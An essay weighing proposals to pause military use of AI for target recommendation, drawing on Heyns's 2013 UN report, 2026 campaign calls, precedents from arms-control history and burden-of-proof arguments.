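Christof Heyns, a law professor who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked for a pause 13 years before Nature did. In a report to the UN Human Rights Council (2013), he called on all states to stop testing, producing, buying, transferring and using "lethal autonomous robots" until they had agreed on an international framework. No army had yet deployed a fully autonomous one. Heyns wanted to act early because, although people know too little about a new weapon to write good rules before it exists,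 powerful interests may defend it once it does.

States discussed Heyns's report on 30 May 2013, the first time they had taken up fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Article 36 is a campaign group that shares its name with the rule on reviewing new weapons. States did not agree to the moratorium Heyns wanted, even though none of them had the weapons it would have covered. It will be harder to make them pause software that they are using in wars.

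On 27 March 2026, the group made its own appeal in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), asking states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations. Human Rights Watch followed in June with its call for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The same month, a coalition of campaign groups published *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026), which covers the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The signatories included Amnesty International, Access Now and Stop Killer Robots, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*.

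| Call | Who would have to act | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns, 2013 | States | All work on lethal autonomous robots from testing to use | An agreed international framework |
| Nature, March 2026 | States | AI in war | Agreed laws |
| Article 36, March 2026 | States | AI as a basis for target recommendations | "Necessary international rules and guardrails" |
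| Human Rights Watch, June 2026 | States | AI as the basis for targeting decisions | Steps on data, human control, deliberation and reliability |
| Joint statement, June 2026 | Companies and states | Supply and use of AI for the kill chain | The main demand sets no end |

An army could apparently meet Human Rights Watch's conditions by itself, by changing its data, its software and the time its officers get. Unlike the others, these conditions would not depend on Russia's vote.

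CADE reports that the groups behind the joint statement also want companies to stop selling, servicing or exporting decision-support systems for human targeting. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that one company's refusal achieves little when others will take the contract. Even if every large company refused, armies could still run the models they can already download.

### Stopping while the enemy carries on

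Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister at the time of the A Coruña summit, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Two rival armies might both prefer a world without AI targeting, but each is safer keeping the software whatever the other does, so both keep it. *Global, selective, or both?* cites a similar argument from a US commission on AI, which said the United States could not give up autonomous weapons while its enemies kept them.

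The prisoner's dilemma fits the United States and China better than it fits the wars in which armies have used AI most. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if neither used the technology than if both did. The United States and Israel have much better AI software than Iran or Hamas, so they are better off in those wars when both sides use it than when neither does.

Militaries would lose less from a pause in such wars than the objection implies. US forces settled at a few hundred targets a day in Iran, and something other than software probably limited that pace. But militaries would still be giving up an advantage and getting nothing from the enemy in return, so a voluntary pause is unlikely.

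Countries that paused might gain support from their allies and their own voters. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, links the strength of the Western alliance to its moral legitimacy, which more strikes like the one in Minab could damage. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, disputes the claim that slower American AI development would let China win a race, arguing that it misreads China's capabilities. His argument is about AI development in general, so it only indirectly supports a pause in using AI for targeting.

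A similar argument followed a 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. One academic objected in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* that researchers should engage with the weapons rather than leave the work to others. A defender of the letter replied in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that the critic never said how an arms race would end. The question of how the race would end also applies to Brekelmans's dilemma. If the dilemma is real, carrying on is the outcome both sides should want to avoid, and the sensible response is a pause that each side keeps only as long as the other does.

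### Catching a cheat

A conditional pause works only if each side can tell whether the other has stopped, but satellites cannot photograph software that ranks targets. Heyns pointed out that even the legal review of new weapons is a matter of "internal introspection, not external inspection". States review their own weapons in good faith and need not publish the results.

Most of the law of war already works without inspectors to check decisions such as a commander's judgement of proportionality. Armies follow the rules, when they do, because of orders, military lawyers, courts and the fear of exposure. Software that many analysts use every day is also hard to hide, as the six officers who described Lavender showed.

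But their account appeared about six months after the bombing began. That may be soon enough to embarrass a government, but it is too late for a general who has to decide today whether the enemy is cheating. A parliament that can demand logs could hold its own army to a pause now. Nobody has a working method for verifying a pause between two rivals who distrust each other, which is a strong reason to begin with limits that a country would accept even if its enemy ignored them.

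### Too many things called AI

An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that the debate over killer robots has drawn attention away from the many other military uses of AI. Human Rights Watch similarly warns against regulating AI as if it were a single weapon. Both criticisms fairly apply to Nature's wording.

These objections are less damaging to a pause on target generation alone. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* separates target generation from defensive interception, fire control, autonomous platforms and swarms, and cyber and information operations. If researchers can sort real systems into those groups, a government can pause target generation without stopping the others.

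The hard cases for a pause are in target generation. Guyot and Moyes want to halt AI as "a basis" for recommendations, but they also say that future rules should stop it from being "the primary basis" for life and death decisions, which is a different threshold. If software flags a truck in a drone video and an analyst then spends a day confirming that it carries missiles, the software is one basis for the strike but arguably not the primary one.

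An army could ask whether a target would have been on its list without the software. That test would cover most of the names on Lavender's list and the labourers' vehicle near Barisha, which no person had spotted. It would not cover Ibrahim Biari, whom Israel already wanted to kill. Lawyers would still argue about some cases, as they do about what counts as a military objective.

### Uses that protect people

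A pause could also lead to deaths. Heyns's report lists American guns that automatically destroy incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. Heyns acknowledges the argument that rejecting autonomous technology altogether might mean failing to protect life.

The part of this objection about interception is easier to answer. Nearly every proposal for a narrower pause would still allow systems such as guns that fire at mortar rounds, because they are not used to target people.

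Software that protects civilians from the army's own strikes is harder to exempt, because it runs on the same screens and often uses the same data as the software that finds targets. One solution is to let AI take targets off a list but not add any. Such a rule would still allow the comparison of satellite images that might have saved the school in Minab, and an alert that a family has entered a building.

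Armies could abuse a rule that let software remove targets from a list but not recommend them. If planners listed every building in a district and let the software remove the ones it classified as civilian, the software would in effect be choosing the targets. The rule would therefore also have to require that a person have a reason for each target before the software checks it. Even then, armies would lose any benefit from software that recognises a missile launcher better than a tired analyst does. Supporters of a pause on recommendations should accept that this loss might be real.

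### Countries under invasion

Ukraine has the best reason to reject a pause, because Russia would probably not observe one. Under the narrower proposals, Ukraine could still use drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts the signal, provided a pilot had chosen the target, because the software guides the weapon but does not recommend what to hit. But Ukraine would lose software that searches drone video for Russian guns, while Russia would keep its own.

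An exemption for countries defending themselves would be useless in practice, because almost every government at war says that it is defending itself. The law of war also applies equally to both sides, whoever started the fighting, because otherwise each side would decide that the rules bound only the other.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines suggests that countries might abandon a pause on using AI in war when they feel threatened. The Conversation's *What killer robots mean for the future of war* mentions evidence that both Russia and Ukraine have used landmines since the 2022 invasion, although Ukraine belongs to the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave it.

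An exemption based on the target and its location would work better. Finding a howitzer in a field at the front helps Ukraine and endangers few civilians, while finding a suspected fighter in a block of flats endangers many. Both armies could use it, so nobody would have to settle who was the aggressor. I think the objection defeats a pause without exceptions, but not one that covers only people and buildings in places where civilians live.

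### Relying on the rules that exist

Russia and India have argued that the existing rules of war are enough to regulate AI, according to Dawn's *Laws for LAWS*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees because those rules govern human decisions, and an autonomous weapon attacks without one. This objection is weaker for decision-support systems, where a person still decides.

For decision support, the difficulty is turning principles into orders. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act and is responsible for AI recommendations that he or she neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 contains principles but does not yet define an operational standard. The duty to verify targets still applies, but reminding the commander of it would not help much.

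Militaries could impose a pause through their own rules, without a treaty. Heyns praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as a form of moratorium because it banned developing or fielding some of them unless officials first followed set procedures. An army could quickly issue a similar order for targeting software, but it could cancel the order just as quickly.

Existing law may already require a pause for every inadequately tested system, which may be more than the people who rely on that law intend. Human Rights Watch argues that the rules on attack assume a commander can foresee how a system will behave, so an army that fields one before testing it properly lacks the information it needs to comply. It adds that withdrawing a bad system later is not a sufficient safeguard, because the army has by then tested it on real people. On this reading, the pause would end for each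 system once its tests were good enough, and it would not need a diplomatic agreement.

### Lasers, landmines and nuclear tests

States have restricted weapons by agreement for centuries. Scientific American recounts that France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed to ban poison bullets in 1675, while they were at war. Three cases from the twentieth century are closer to what Nature's editors had in mind.

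| | What stopped | Was it in use? | Who checked? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding-laser ban, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Hardly | No inspectors | It is still in force |
| National landmine moratoria, from 1992 | Mostly exports | Yes, in many wars | Mainly the governments themselves | A treaty in 1997, without the largest powers |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Test explosions by three countries | Yes, but not in combat | Each side, from a distance | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

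The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments are also discussing autonomous weapons. When it was agreed, a Chinese company had offered a blinding laser for sale and the US Army was developing a laser that could blind, but no army relied on such weapons. The ban still allows rangefinders and other military lasers, even though some can damage eyes. Governments seem to have complied without inspections, probably because they gave up so little. They would give up more by pausing targeting software, because the armies that have it use it every day.

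In 1992 the United States halted exports of anti-personnel mines for a year, and later extended the halt. Dozens of other governments adopted moratoria over the next few years, though many still let their armies lay mines. In 1996 CCW members, who had to decide by consensus, agreed on tighter restrictions instead of a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 governments signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. Treaty members report on their own stockpiles, and campaigners publish a yearly survey of who has used mines and who has been hurt.

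In the nuclear test moratorium, governments stopped first and negotiated afterwards, as Nature's editors want them to do with AI in war. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended tests in late 1958, around the time that talks on a ban opened in Geneva. They could detect large explosions abroad by using seismometers and sampling the air for fallout. France did not join the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

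On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and carried out dozens of explosions in about two months. It must have prepared many of them while the moratorium still held. The United States resumed within weeks. Two years later the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain did sign a treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

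Landmines are the closest precedent for AI targeting. Both were already in use when people began to object, and many armies wanted to keep them. The CCW's consensus rule blocked a ban on landmines and would be just as much of an obstacle to a ban on AI targeting, which the CCW's talks do not cover. But a landmine leaves a casing and a recognisable injury, while an air strike recommended by software causes the same wounds as any other air strike. Campaigners against AI targeting have much less to show people, so I expect them to make slower progress.

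The landmine treaty also came about differently from the editorial's proposal, in which all governments stop first and then agree on a law. A few governments restricted themselves, others copied them, and the willing ones wrote a treaty while the largest powers stayed out. The nuclear powers did stop testing first, but there were only three of them, they could detect one another's large tests, and none was using nuclear weapons in a war.

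An older ban shows what can happen when a pause depends on a future meeting. In 1899 states agreed at The Hague to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, partly because inaccurate bombing would harm civilians, as Alternatives Humanitaires explains. In 1907 some states renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference. The First World War broke out before the conference met, and Germany and France, which had not joined the renewal, bombed each other's towns from the air.

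### Limiting uses instead of the technology

The treaties that lasted were narrow. The laser protocol bans a weapon designed for one purpose, and the 1963 test ban left out the tests hardest to detect. Heyns also cited experts who thought that rules on robots should focus on intent or use, because robots combine many technologies that have peaceful uses. The University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* quotes him as asking "how big a role it should be allowed to play".

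National legislatures can act without waiting for an agreement in Geneva. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress asks the US Congress to put limits in the 2027 defence bill.

A rule could require an officer to spend at least 30 minutes on each target. One officer could then approve up to 16 targets in an eight-hour shift, compared with 1,440 at 20 seconds each. An army that wanted to strike 1,000 targets in a day would need 63 officers working full shifts on nothing else, which a large air force could supply. The rule could apply to every target, so it would not need to define AI, and the army's own records would show whether officers had followed it.

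The groups behind the joint statement doubt that this would be enough. They write that "currently no technical or procedural fixes" can prevent the harm, and they expect human review to become a formality. A minimum review time would address part of that worry, but an officer who spends 30 minutes on a review could still be misled by the information on the screen.

Requiring human review does much less to limit the number of strikes than to prevent mistaken identity. An army with 63 reviewers can still hit 1,000 targets a day, all of them lawful. Someone who mainly fears mistaken identity should therefore prefer restrictions, which keep whatever help the software gives. There is a better reason to want a pause if the main concern is the amount of bombing, because the software would no longer supply targets, but this works only if the army doesn't respond by bombing whole districts with less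 information.

### Who has to prove what

Heyns wrote that the "onus is on those who wish to deploy" autonomous robots, and that they would need considerable proof. Guyot and Moyes take the same view of targeting software, and think that "imagined benefits for civilians in hypothetical scenarios" should not outweigh the harm people have suffered in real wars. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) makes a similar argument in reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defended autonomous weapons as a possible improvement on soldiers. It says the weapons should be judged by how armies would use them in practice.

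The advice to look at real wars is good, but it does not settle the matter. Guyot and Moyes compare real harm with imagined benefits, when the useful comparison is between a war with AI and the same war without it. The deaths in Gaza are real, but the number of people who would have died there without Lavender is as hypothetical as any benefit a software company promises.

Armies have published no such comparison, so the result often depends on who has the burden of proof. In Somalia, civilian deaths per strike rose after Maven arrived, but the rules on strikes were loosened at about the same time. Armies can't use these figures to show that AI reduces harm, so they should stop using it if the burden is on them. But if critics must prove that AI increases harm, armies may carry on, because the looser rules could explain the rise.

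Another approach is to put the burden of proof on neither side and ask which choice would probably kill fewer people. Suppose a campaign without AI would kill 1,000 civilians. With AI, it would kill 800 if the software helps and 1,500 if it leads to many more strikes. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average with AI is 1,150, so a pause would save an average of 150 lives. AI is the better choice only if the chance that it helps is above about 71 per cent (500 ÷ 700).

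I made up those figures, but I made the bad outcome larger than the good one for a reason. Software can save at most the people the army would otherwise have killed, but an army with a much longer list of targets could kill several times that many. The danger is smaller with a tool that only warns about civilians. If it would save 200 people when it works and lead to 20 extra deaths when it gives false reassurance, it needs only a 9 per cent chance of working to be worth using (20 ÷ 220).

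Armies should have to prove the case for using software that adds targets, but software that only removes targets should be allowed unless critics prove the case against it.

Secrecy is another reason to make armies prove that target-finding software has a benefit. Only they have the strike records, so if critics had to prove harm instead, an army could protect its software by publishing nothing. Having to prove a benefit gives the army a reason to release the records.

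A pause might prevent anyone from gathering the proof. Armies can partly avoid this problem by running the software without letting anyone act on it. Analysts would choose targets as before, the program would make its own list, and investigators would later compare both with what was at each site. An army could also give the program the data that planners had before the strike on Minab and see whether it flagged the school. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor test for another, so an army would have to repeat the tests in each new war.

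Such a trial could measure how often the software mistakes a school for a barracks, but not how many more strikes commanders would order once the software gave them a longer list of targets.
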